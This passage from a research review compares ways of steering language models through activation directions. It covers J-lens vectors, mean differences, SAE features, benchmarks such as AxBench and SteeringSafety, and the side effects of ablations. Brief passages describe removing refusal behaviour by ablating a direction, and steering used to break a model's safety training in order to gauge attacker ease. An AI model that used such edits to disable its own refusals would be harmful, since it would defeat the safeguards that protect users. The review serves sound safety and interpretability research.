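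The swaps are better evidence than the ablations. A large divergence after an ablation could mean that the direction mattered for the question, or only that removing it disrupted the model. A swap that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce the one answer that fits the new intermediate. So the Jacobian correction seems to help with writing to activations as well as reading them, at least in Claude.

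All the intermediates in this comparison were single-token words. That is a fair test of the three lenses, since each requires a starting token. The comparison doesn't show how well the lenses would do against directions computed from texts.

### Code fences and invented entities

Galeone and colleagues asked whether the direction that best detects a behavior is also the one that controls it. It was for the output format of Gemma 2-2B, where one token-anchored direction both detected code fences and removed them. The change was abrupt, with fences in every answer at steering strengths below 2.5 and in none above 3.5. Ten directions made from irrelevant pairs of tokens had no effect.

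They also computed a data-derived format direction by contrasting activations on fenced and unfenced answers. It was nearly at right angles to the token-anchored one. But they give no steering result for it, so we can't tell from the format experiment which construction steers better.

One experiment used questions about invented entities to compare two detector directions with a third direction, meant to produce refusals. The refusal direction is the average of the unembedding rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average of the rows for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

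| Detector | Source | Contrast | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Activations | Invented and real entities | −0.06 |
| Cautious openings | Unembedding rows | Cautious and confident first words | 0.12 |

Both detectors separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but they had different effects when used for steering. Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less. Adding the direction for cautious openings at a strength of 15 cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% of the invented entities, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real ones. An SAE feature that was active for 88% of invented entities and no real ones had no effect on refusals, even when the researchers amplified it 50-fold. The refusal direction was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

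Galeone and colleagues conclude that models detect invented entities and act on this knowledge through separate computations. They also say that only directions from the output vocabulary had causal power in their tests. To bridge the gap, they rotated the direction for cautious openings 15° toward the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_det + sin θ · d_ref⊥,

where d_det is the direction for cautious openings and d_ref⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. They then tried the rotated direction on 115 new questions, again at a strength of 15.

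| Questions | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible invented facts (30) | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known real facts (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The model falsely refused one of the 55 real questions (1.8%). With so few questions, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to almost 10%. At a strength of 10, the model refused no real questions, but it refused only 57% of the obvious inventions and 33% of the plausible ones.

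### Does the hallucination result show a gap between knowing and acting?

The mean difference did fail, but the study doesn't show that deriving it from texts was the cause, because the two directions also represent different concepts. The mean difference contrasts invented with real entities, while the refusal direction contrasts refusing with answering.

A fairer text-derived direction would contrast invented entities that Gemma refuses to discuss with invented entities it makes up answers about. Gemma refuses about 30% of the time, so the necessary texts already exist.

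The choice of contrast may also explain why the mean difference backfired. Gemma usually fabricates when asked about an invented entity, so its average activation on those questions mostly reflects a model about to fabricate, and steering toward that average could well increase fabrication. If so, the same mean difference should have the opposite effect in Llama 3.2 1B, which refuses such questions by default. This is a guess, because Galeone and colleagues steered Llama only with token-anchored directions.

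Other results fit this explanation. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts stopped models from refusing harmful requests. This also contrasts kinds of questions, but the models normally refused the harmful kind. In Sadeghi and Becker's fixed-budget study, a mean difference for questions the model couldn't answer did make it abstain more often.

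The cosine of 0.12 is also weak evidence about how knowledge relates to refusal, because the two word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. Suppose all the unembedding rows had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. The cautious direction has five words on each side and the refusal direction has four, so each shared word adds or subtracts 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05. Two of them add and one subtracts, for a dot product of 0.05. The lengths of the two directions would be √0.4 and √0.5, so their cosine would be

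0.05 / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11.

Real rows vary in length and are not all at right angles to each other, so the close match with 0.12 may be partly luck. But a small positive cosine from these lists can be explained without a theory of knowledge and action.

Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and take the agreement as a sign that the result doesn't depend on their choice of tokens. But they used the same words in every model, so the overlap was the same too. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after. Both directions come only from the output weights, so this similarity mainly shows that tuning barely changed the relevant rows.

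They don't treat the cosine as a test of whether a behavior is steerable. Llama's cosine is the highest of the four models but still only 0.20, and Llama refuses questions about invented entities even without steering.

The held-out test doesn't show whether the rotation helped, because it compares the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the refusal rate was 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% after the 15° rotation. The last two rates differ by one question. The rotated direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the original, so the rotation probably accounts for little of the gain on the held-out questions.

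The study still supports the narrower but useful conclusion that even a perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that adding a direction will push the model the right way.

### Removing the tool's name from a tool direction

Removing the vocabulary part of a text-derived direction and steering with the rest is a more controlled test of whether the direction works through the vocabulary. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* applies this test to a model's choice among tools.

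For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two example requests. They used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering direction. They added 0.7 times this difference once to the activation for a new request, and counted a success if the model wrote the full name of the target tool. At the last layer, this succeeded for 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, in eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

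They then split each direction into a part along the target name's output direction and a remainder. The output direction is the unembedding row for the name's first token, adjusted for the final normalization. On 30 pairs at the last layer, three instruction-tuned models gave these results:

| Direction | Calls switched to the target |
|---|---|
| Full text-derived direction | 77–97% |
| Part along the target's name, at its own length | 0–7% |
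| Same part, stretched to the full length | 93–100% |
| Remainder, stretched to the full length | 0–17% |

Neither part switched many calls by itself at its natural length, but together they switched most of them. This is likely because the remainder still makes the model less likely to name the original tool. Raising the likelihood of one name and lowering that of the other may be enough to change the model's choice when neither is enough alone.

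These figures show the problem with rescaling in the split-vector experiments. A component can steer almost perfectly when scaled up but have almost no effect at the size it had in the original direction.

The results are different in the middle layers. For the next test, the researchers gave the tools names that each start with a different token. They then compared directions of equal length on requests they had not used to build the directions. The counts below are successful switches out of 210. The output direction here is the difference between the two tool names' output directions.

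| Model and layer | Text-derived direction | Same direction without its output part | Output direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, the text-derived direction works only through the tool names, and the names' own output directions work better. In the middle layers, the text-derived direction keeps most of its effect without the names' output directions. Removing the output directions of all 15 tools made little further difference. With the original tool names, 92–100% of the switches at these middle layers survived.

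The text-derived direction works better only in a fairly narrow band of layers. In Gemma, the output direction was already ahead by layer 23, with 203 switches against 170. The researchers picked the middle layers in the table because the gap was largest there, which somewhat exaggerates the text-derived direction's advantage. It still did better at those layers when they held out different requests.

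The tool-calling study also tried a Fisher discriminant. It clearly beat the mean difference only at Gemma's middle layer, where it produced 112 switches against 92 on the original tool list. Elsewhere it was slightly better at best and often worse. Two examples per tool are too few to estimate how much activations vary among requests for the same tool, so this is a weak test of the discriminant as a steering direction.

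The strong remainder in this study may be compatible with the weak one in Claude, because the two studies removed different things. Gurnee and colleagues removed the part that J-lens vectors could reproduce, while the tool-calling researchers removed only output directions, which apply to the last layer. A middle-layer direction could have no component along a tool name's unembedding row and still overlap with the J-lens vector for that name. Repeating the tool-calling experiment with J-lens vectors would show whether the remainder's effect in the middle layers also depends on J-space.

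### Steering away from "what does this mean"

Another small experiment used J-lens vectors to change behaviors that are hard to reduce to saying a particular word. Researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6-27B using 25 short texts, then searched its readouts for "meta-tokens", which suggest what kind of processing the model is doing. Many were Chinese, because the model's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases.

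When the model read puns or lines of verse without an introduction, tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the middle layers. The researchers steered away from the J-lens vectors for these tokens, sampled 50 responses per prompt, and had another model judge whether each response recognized the wordplay or the verse. For "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unsteered model explained the pun, while the steered one praised the egg's nutritional value. Steering away from the J-lens vectors consistently reduced recognition, while steering with random vectors had little or no effect. For each vector and prompt, the researchers used the highest strength they found that kept the output coherent, so a poor choice of strength didn't put the random vectors at a disadvantage.

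They found a similar effect for a token meaning "most likely", which appeared before the model hedged. On five open-ended questions, the unsteered model committed to a single answer in fewer than 12% of responses. Steering away from the token made it commit much more often.

However, ablating the tokens for "what does this mean" generally did nothing. The researchers suspect that the J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so ablation leaves part of the concept behind while a strong negative push cancels it. The push may instead add something the model would not normally compute, in which case the effect would be weaker evidence of how Qwen usually recognizes a pun.

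In a third case, on questions about the least common multiple of two numbers, the token "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the middle layers, but steering with its J-lens vector did not affect the answer. The researchers then computed directions from texts by averaging the activations over 20 prompts with the same greatest common divisor and subtracting the average over all the divisors tested. Swapping the direction for 9 with the direction for 3 changed the model's answer for 27 and 90 from 270 to 810. These numbers equal 27 × 90 divided by 9 and by 3, so the model seems to divide the product by the greatest common divisor, at least some of the time.

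This experiment used the token-anchored readout as a hint about what to look for, and steered with the text-derived directions. As with the invented entities, the two kinds of direction represented different things. The token-anchored direction was for "gcd", which names an operation, while the text-derived directions represented the operation's result. The J-lens vectors for "9" and "3" would be better to compare with them.

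The experiment covers few prompts in one model, and the researchers chose the tokens after seeing where they appeared. An automated search found only a few other convincing candidates. The experiment also included no text-derived direction for recognizing puns, so we don't know whether one would have worked as well as the J-lens vectors.

### How much do the tests favor words?

Most of these experiments count a trial as a success if a certain word appears. In the tool-calling study, that word is the name of a tool, and the prompt already contains the answer up to that name. The text-derived directions therefore come from activations in which the model is about to write different tool names, so they are unusually close to token-anchored directions.

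The model also sometimes adapts its arguments to the new tool. For example, after a switch from the stock-price tool to the search tool, Gemma searched for "Apple stock price". But writing the new tool's name into the answer without steering has a similar effect, so the adapted arguments don't show that steering changed anything beyond the name. Steering also failed to separate tools whose names begin with the same token. On a list of 15 tools from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, steering at the last layer usually reached the right group of tools with a shared first token. But it never switched between two tools in the same group, in tests of 30 pairs on each of three models.

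J-lens vectors can do more than raise the probability of their own word. When Claude was completing a rhyming couplet and had planned to end it with "fight", swapping in "light" changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning". Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name a different country. Ablating the J-lens vector for France in the early part of the middle layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. Ablating the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. If the vector only made the model more likely to say "France", removing it early should not have made the model say it more often.

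The choice of concepts may introduce a larger bias. Gurnee and colleagues tested 192 swaps in questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. Of these, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. A study limited to countries would have made J-lens vectors look far more reliable than they were across all four categories.

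The number words are single tokens, so having a one-token name isn't enough for a J-lens vector to work. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match their J-lens vectors. The Qwen results for 9 and 3 show that text-derived directions can steer some numerical steps, but they don't distinguish between these explanations, and they come from a different model.

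The most direct evidence on single-token names comes from comparing the J-lens with the template lens, which computes its vectors from texts. Neither was clearly better on these names, as the template lens did modestly better at swaps on one set of questions and modestly worse on another. On longer names, template-lens swaps remain successful, while J-lens swaps become much less successful.

A text-derived direction can match a J-lens vector even on the tasks where J-lens vectors do best, if the texts suit the outcome. The passages for the template lens leave the model about to say the word. The prompt for a concept vector, such as "Tell me about lightning", leaves it about to write a paragraph on lightning, and a contrast between invented and real countries doesn't directly concern refusing. In these experiments, how well the contrast matches the outcome seems to matter at least as much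 as whether the direction came from texts or from the vocabulary.

For many uses of steering, success doesn't depend on a particular word. A flattering answer, for example, rarely contains the word "flattery." None of these experiments compares the two kinds of direction fairly on such a trait. A fair test for flattery would compare its J-lens vector with the mean difference between flattering and frank answers, scale both to have the same side effect on neutral text, and have someone judge the whole answers.

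## Benchmarks of steering success and side effects

AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, uses another model to grade whole answers across hundreds of concepts, whereas most of the experiments above look for a particular word. Several later studies have reused its scoring.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions. Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive half by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and the Gemma model wrote the negative half as ordinary answers. The two halves differ in author as well as in concept, so the difference between their means could reflect both.

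In the detection task, each method classifies about 72 new texts by whether they contain the concept. Some of the negative texts are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept is river banks, a negative text might be about a savings bank.

In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions while each method pushes it toward the concept, at 14 different strengths. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

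3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. Two answers from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who later used the same scoring, show the effect. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. This got 2, 0 and 1, so zero overall.

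For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. These are averages over both models and all layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | not tested | 0.615–0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
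| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting here means telling the model to include the concept, or asking a model whether a text contains it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the positive answers more likely.

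The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when it scores 1 on all three counts. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at least 76% of the answers steered with the mean difference scored zero. Prompting scored much higher, especially in the larger model, where it got about 1.07.

Probes were among the best detectors and nearly the worst steering directions, as expected from the theory above. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of one vector, and it scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so the weak results of the other directions are not a limit of adding one vector. The mean difference beat SAE features in about 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win, which is a smaller lead than the averages suggest.

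The detection results are less informative. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so a method can do well on this task by detecting which words a text uses. A monitor for deception or hidden intentions would need to detect more than word choice.

### The case for SAE features

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features did poorly partly because Neuronpedia's automatic labels lean toward individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) raises the related objection that AxBench fixes its list of concepts in advance, while an SAE learns its features without such a list.

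Choosing features by how well they detected the concept in the training data raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched SAE features to concepts using the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B, recorded how often each feature was active in each post, and looked for features whose activity matched the tags. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that had little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

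On several forums, the resulting features scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench. LoRA scored about 0.6 there for this model, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for SAE features. Prompting still did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen also ran several comparisons to find out where the improvement came from:

- A hundred random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so the new steering procedure explains little of the gain.
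- Using a sparser SAE made little difference.
- Dropping the requirement that a feature affect the output lowered scores only modestly.
- The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

The last comparison is the clearest evidence that choosing better features matters, because it keeps the label source fixed. The rest of the gain came with the new labels, which probably describe the features better. But the new labels are also simpler, and the prompting scores rose too. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier concepts, though the comparisons don't show how much.

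The new features nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap comes from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

They claim in their paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and their scores are well above the 0.16 to 0.32 that AxBench reports for the mean difference in the same model. But they did not test the mean difference on their own concepts, where it might also have scored higher. They also describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. The actual difference is that the later study used more answers to choose the strength.

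Two other results limit the conclusion. In the paper's tests, the SAEs available for Llama 3.1 8B did not steer it well. The paper also reports answers that the judge seems to have marked wrongly. One answer, steered toward "cavalry", turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a hungry horse, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. Such errors would affect every method, though perhaps not equally.

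A third group, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), combined the two kinds of direction in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They rebuilt activations from only the SAE features that differed most between positive and negative texts, then took the mean difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 1,000 features raised the success rate for five of six behaviors and lowered it slightly for refusal. The average gain was about 4 percentage points, or about two more successes out of 50 prompts per behavior, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

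Seemingly minor choices can affect steering success more than the choice between these methods. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the training texts and the algorithm the same and changed only which token's activation they used to compute the direction. Each prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, and the success rate ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which one they used. Choosing a token at each layer by its attention to the words that set the concept raised the rate to 78%.

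For fears, such as a fear of marriage, one formatting token gave 10% and another gave 75%. For moods, the same two tokens gave 99% and 73%. Similar effects appeared with mean differences, PCA and logistic regression. A benchmark that uses one token position for every method could therefore rank the methods differently if it used another position.

### Predicting which features will steer

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE's weights could predict which features steer well, without trying them all. For each feature, they found the lowest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. They then compared this strength with how crowded the feature's surroundings were, measured by its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary.

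Features in crowded regions usually needed less steering strength. The relationship was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55. At that layer, measurements made before steering separated easy features from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.82. In the other Gemma tests that Khan and colleagues considered reliable, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.74. The correlation was weaker in Llama and absent in Qwen3 8B among the features that responded to steering. It also disappeared near the final layer of the smaller Gemma model.

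Even at its best, crowding only helps to rank features. It predicted almost nothing about the actual strength required, so a researcher would still have to test several values.

The correlation probably arises because steering along one feature also moves activations along its neighbors. If two features have a cosine of 0.4, adding 5 units of one adds 2 units along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbors of easy features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of hard ones, so they probably helped raise the refusal rate.

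This could also make easy features worse for precise steering, because the push would also affect any neighbors that represent things other than refusal. Khan and colleagues have not yet measured this, so their method predicts how easily a feature steers the model but not the side effects of steering with it. They also tested only refusal, and their keyword-based classifier found just 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

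### A missing comparison

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an AxBench score for a token-anchored direction. Wu and colleagues tested only data-derived directions, and Jørgensen and Hansen added more SAE features. Nobody seems to have tested an unembedding contrast or a J-lens vector on the same concepts with the same judge.

Barez and colleagues' survey describes J-lens vectors as useful for steering, but treats the logit lens and tuned lens mainly as tools for reading activations. This may understate how useful plain unembedding rows are for steering, since Galeone and colleagues used them to stop Gemma from adding code fences. However, this evidence doesn't show how well J-lens vectors or unembedding rows would perform when a judge grades the whole answer.

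The closest large test is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, which steered 19 models toward 300 words each. Adding a word's J-lens vector nearly always made that word the top candidate. The one exception was Qwen3-8B, where this worked for only 52% of words when the vector was added about halfway through the model, but for 98.7% about three quarters of the way through. The study also used the dot products between words' J-lens vectors to predict how steering toward one word would affect the others. Across models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, compared with almost zero when the researchers shuffled the words. Some side effects of adding a J-lens vector can therefore be predicted without running the steered model. But the test measured only scores for single words, so a model that repeated the target word endlessly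 could have passed it.

Many AxBench concepts are close to single words, which would suit token-anchored directions. Others, such as code containing syntax errors, have no obvious token. A fair comparison with data-derived directions would report results for the two groups separately.

### What counts as equal strength

AxBench tests each method at its own best strength, which is a reasonable way to measure how well it can do but doesn't show which direction causes the least damage for a given effect. The concept score alone would also be misleading. *Steerable by Design* (2026) used AxBench-style scoring on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model steered with mean differences. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82, but the combined score for fluency and following instructions fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04,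 but the concept score was still rising because the judge detected the concept in text that no longer made sense. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found the same trade-off.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left punctuation and function words out of its human ratings because it is hard to tell a model successfully steered toward commas, for example, from a broken one.

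Directions have different lengths, so giving them all the same coefficient α doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why even mean differences vary so much in length. Individual pairs of texts differ by similar amounts in every dataset, but differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average. A dataset with inconsistent pairs therefore gives a short vector. A common fix is to scale all directions to the same length, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did before comparing the side effects of principal components with those of a mean difference.

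Steering vectors of equal length can still steer by different amounts, because the same addition changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. Suppose an activation is at right angles to the concept direction. If its length is 10, adding 5 units of the concept gives it a cosine of 0.45 with that direction. If its length is 50, the same addition gives a cosine of only 0.10.

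*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the effects of adding a vector on an activation's angle and on its length. In seven models, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well as ordinary probes when trained on the angle alone, but were close to chance when trained on the length alone. These concepts therefore seem to lie almost entirely in the angle.

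They then steered with one mean difference in six ways, matching the methods so that activations reached the same cosine with the concept direction, either individually or on average. Some methods kept the activation's original length and others let it change. In the example above, adding 9.8 units of the direction raises the cosine to 0.7 and lengthens the activation from 10 units to 14. Rotating the activation gives the same cosine and keeps the length at 10.

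At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer gave the best predictions of ordinary text in every test. Across strong steering settings, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for everything else the model needs to represent, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

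Two studies can therefore use the same direction and achieve the same steering effect but report very different side effects, only because one preserved length and the other did not. Researchers comparing directions should use the same operation for all of them and state what they hold equal.

Matching the side effect itself is more direct, as Sadeghi and Becker did with their fixed KL budget. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which studied whether models report injected pain, scaled random directions until they changed the model's next-token predictions as much as the pain direction did. This required between 0.94 and 1.31 times the pain direction's length. Random controls of equal length would therefore often have been too weak, which could have made the pain direction look more distinctive than it was.

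The difference could be larger for J-lens vectors, which later layers amplify. Matching equalizes only the kind of side effect that the researchers measure.

### What else changes when a safety behavior changes

*SteeringSafety*, by Siu and colleagues, measures how steering one behavior affects others. It steers a model to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then tests it on the rest of the benchmark, which has 18 datasets in all and covers areas such as flattery, moral judgment, political opinions and reasoning. In the refusal tests, steering is meant to break the model's safety training, so they measure how easily an attacker could do so.

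The benchmark defines effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 80% to 90% closes half the gap to 100%, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement, the measure of side effects, is the root mean square of the changes on all the other tests. If there were three other tests and their scores changed by 0, 3 and −6 percentage points, entanglement would be about 3.9 points. It counts unexpected improvements as well as harm.

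The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order. Higher is better, and a negative number means steering made the target behavior worse.

| Method | Direction | Edit | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Mean difference | Ablation at every layer | none / 6.7 / 4.6 | −0.7 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 5.2 / 5.6 / 6.9 |
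| ACE | Mean difference | Ablation, then resetting to the negative texts' average, at one layer | 6.0 / 7.9 / 9.7 | −1.0 / 0.3 / 1.2 | 2.0 / 4.2 / 2.2 |
| CAA | Mean difference from multiple-choice questions | Addition after the instruction, at one layer | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.4 / 4.3 / −0.1 |
| PCA | Principal component | Addition at all tokens, at one layer | −0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | −0.8 / 1.8 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 2.1 / 5.3 |
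| LAT | Principal component of random-pair differences | Addition at all tokens, at several layers | −0.7 / −0.3 / 0.3 | −0.3 / 0.2 / 0.9 | 7.1 / 1.4 / 8.4 |

Ablating a mean difference, as DIM does, clearly worked best for refusal. But CAA also uses a mean difference, and its ratios look more like PCA's. CAA uses different texts from DIM, applies the direction in different places, and adds it instead of removing it. The table therefore doesn't show whether mean differences or principal components have fewer side effects in general. The ratio is also a poor guide when the effect is small. For example, LAT has the highest ratios for bias in two models, but no method achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement there.

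The side effects of steering can depend on the method. Steering Llama to make fewer unsupported claims also reduced its contradictions of the text it was given when the method was PCA, but increased them when the method was CAA.

Side effects also depended heavily on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, with shifts of up to 28% and 25% across the tests. Social behaviors such as flattery and trying to keep the user talking were the most vulnerable to side effects, and one score worsened by 76%. Removing refusal sometimes worsened moral judgment, by up to 26%. Average changes in reasoning were below 2%.

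The standard setup includes the limit on KL divergence mentioned earlier. Dropping this limit often more than doubled the entanglement, so the limit helps. But large side effects remained even with it, perhaps because it applies only to the first word of the model's response to each ordinary instruction. Two directions with the same KL divergence could therefore still differ greatly in how they affect flattery or political answers.

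Steering only when a prompt resembles the target cases also helped with refusal. It was as effective as unrestricted steering, with side effects reduced to about the level of the standard setup. It worked badly for bias because the prompts in those tests are too similar to ordinary ones for the method to distinguish them.

### What J-lens edits leave alone

*SteeringSafety* doesn't include token-anchored directions either. The best evidence on the side effects of these directions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks an edit changes.

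Researchers gave Claude short passages in one language and swapped the J-lens vector for that language with another's while the model read the question. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave the French word for "hello" and France's old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages, and the direct answers changed in essentially every trial.

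The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four kinds of task, including those the swap did not affect. So finding a concept in the readout doesn't show that the model is using it there for the task.

The swap covered only the question, so Claude could have continued in Spanish by looking back at the unedited passage. A second experiment avoids this problem by editing every position. The researchers gave Claude text with lines of a fixed width and swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. When they asked how long a line was, Claude's answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. Yet when Claude continued the text, it broke its lines in the same place as before. Number words did not appear in the J-lens during this task, although Claude must have been tracking the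 line length.

These edits are specific to one concept and leave the model's fluency intact, but they change more than one answer. Someone who only wanted Claude to call the passage French would also get the wrong author, greeting and currency. Whether those extra changes count as success or as side effects depends on the purpose of the edit.

### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed many concepts at once by ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of middle layers. They excluded vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the test would measure effects on its reasoning instead of just blocking its answers. They used three ranges of layers, which they called light, medium and heavy ablation.

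Under heavy ablation, accuracy on multi-step questions with an unstated intermediate step dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The ablation had much less effect on next-token predictions at most positions in ordinary text. The model still wrote fluently, but it tended to make generic predictions when it had to combine clues from the context.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation barely affected sentiment classification, judgments of grammaticality, finding an answer in a given text, or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On translation, summarization, analogies, trivia, code-breaking, sonnet writing and multi-step questions, the ablated model did much worse than the unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Ablation hurt performance on math word problems less when the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest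 that the written text then serves some of the functions that J-space would otherwise serve.

This selectivity is impressive as a research result because it shows that the J-lens finds directions that matter much more for some kinds of processing than for others. Using the same edit to control a deployed model would be very damaging. Ablating a single unwanted concept should do less harm than the experiment, which removed the ten strongest vectors at every token, but it could still impair any reasoning that legitimately uses the concept. For example, a model that cannot represent "poison" may be safer in some conversations but worse at answering a parent's question about household chemicals.

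The damage can also be easy to miss. In Claude, an ablation that almost eliminated multi-step reasoning barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Aparin and Gaintseva used MMLU and perplexity to check for lost capabilities. *SteeringSafety* also tests reasoning mainly with multiple-choice questions, so the low entanglement it reports for reasoning might partly reflect that format, although its edits were also much narrower than the Claude ablation.

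Interventions can also change a model's tone. Ablating the top ten J-lens directions in the first third of the middle layers made three Claude models describe their own experience in much flatter, more mechanical language. Their descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way, reading more like a log of events. Random changes of the same size had little effect on the models' accounts of their own experience. In a separate test on stories, the ablation lowered the graded quality only slightly but still reduced experiential language, so a general quality score would have missed most of the change.

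## Transfer to new prompts, tasks, languages and models

When researchers say that a direction generalizes, they may mean that the same vector still works in a new context, that the same method produces working vectors for new concepts, or that they can find the same concept in another model. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a vector for France may work on every question about France even if the method that produced it fails to produce working vectors for numbers.

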